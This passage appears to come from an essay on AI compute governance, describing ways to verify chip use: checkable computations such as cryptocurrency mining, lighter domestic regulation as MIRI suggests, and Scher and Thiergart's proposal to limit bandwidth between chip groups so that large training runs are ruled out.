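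Some computations produce results that anyone can check. Baker and colleagues mention cryptocurrency mining, in which a quick calculation confirms that a miner did the work. A data centre that says its chips were mining can therefore confirm it by showing the results, without taps or recomputation.

A national regulator may also need less verification than a treaty does. MIRI expects companies to be less willing to break the law than rival states are to break an agreement, and considers some of the international tools excessive for domestic use. A regulator that can demand documents and punish false statements might need only auditors and ordinary logs.

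Physical limits can also replace some monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the much larger amounts of data that the groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the wiring from time to time, but they wouldn't need to read any answers to rule out such training.
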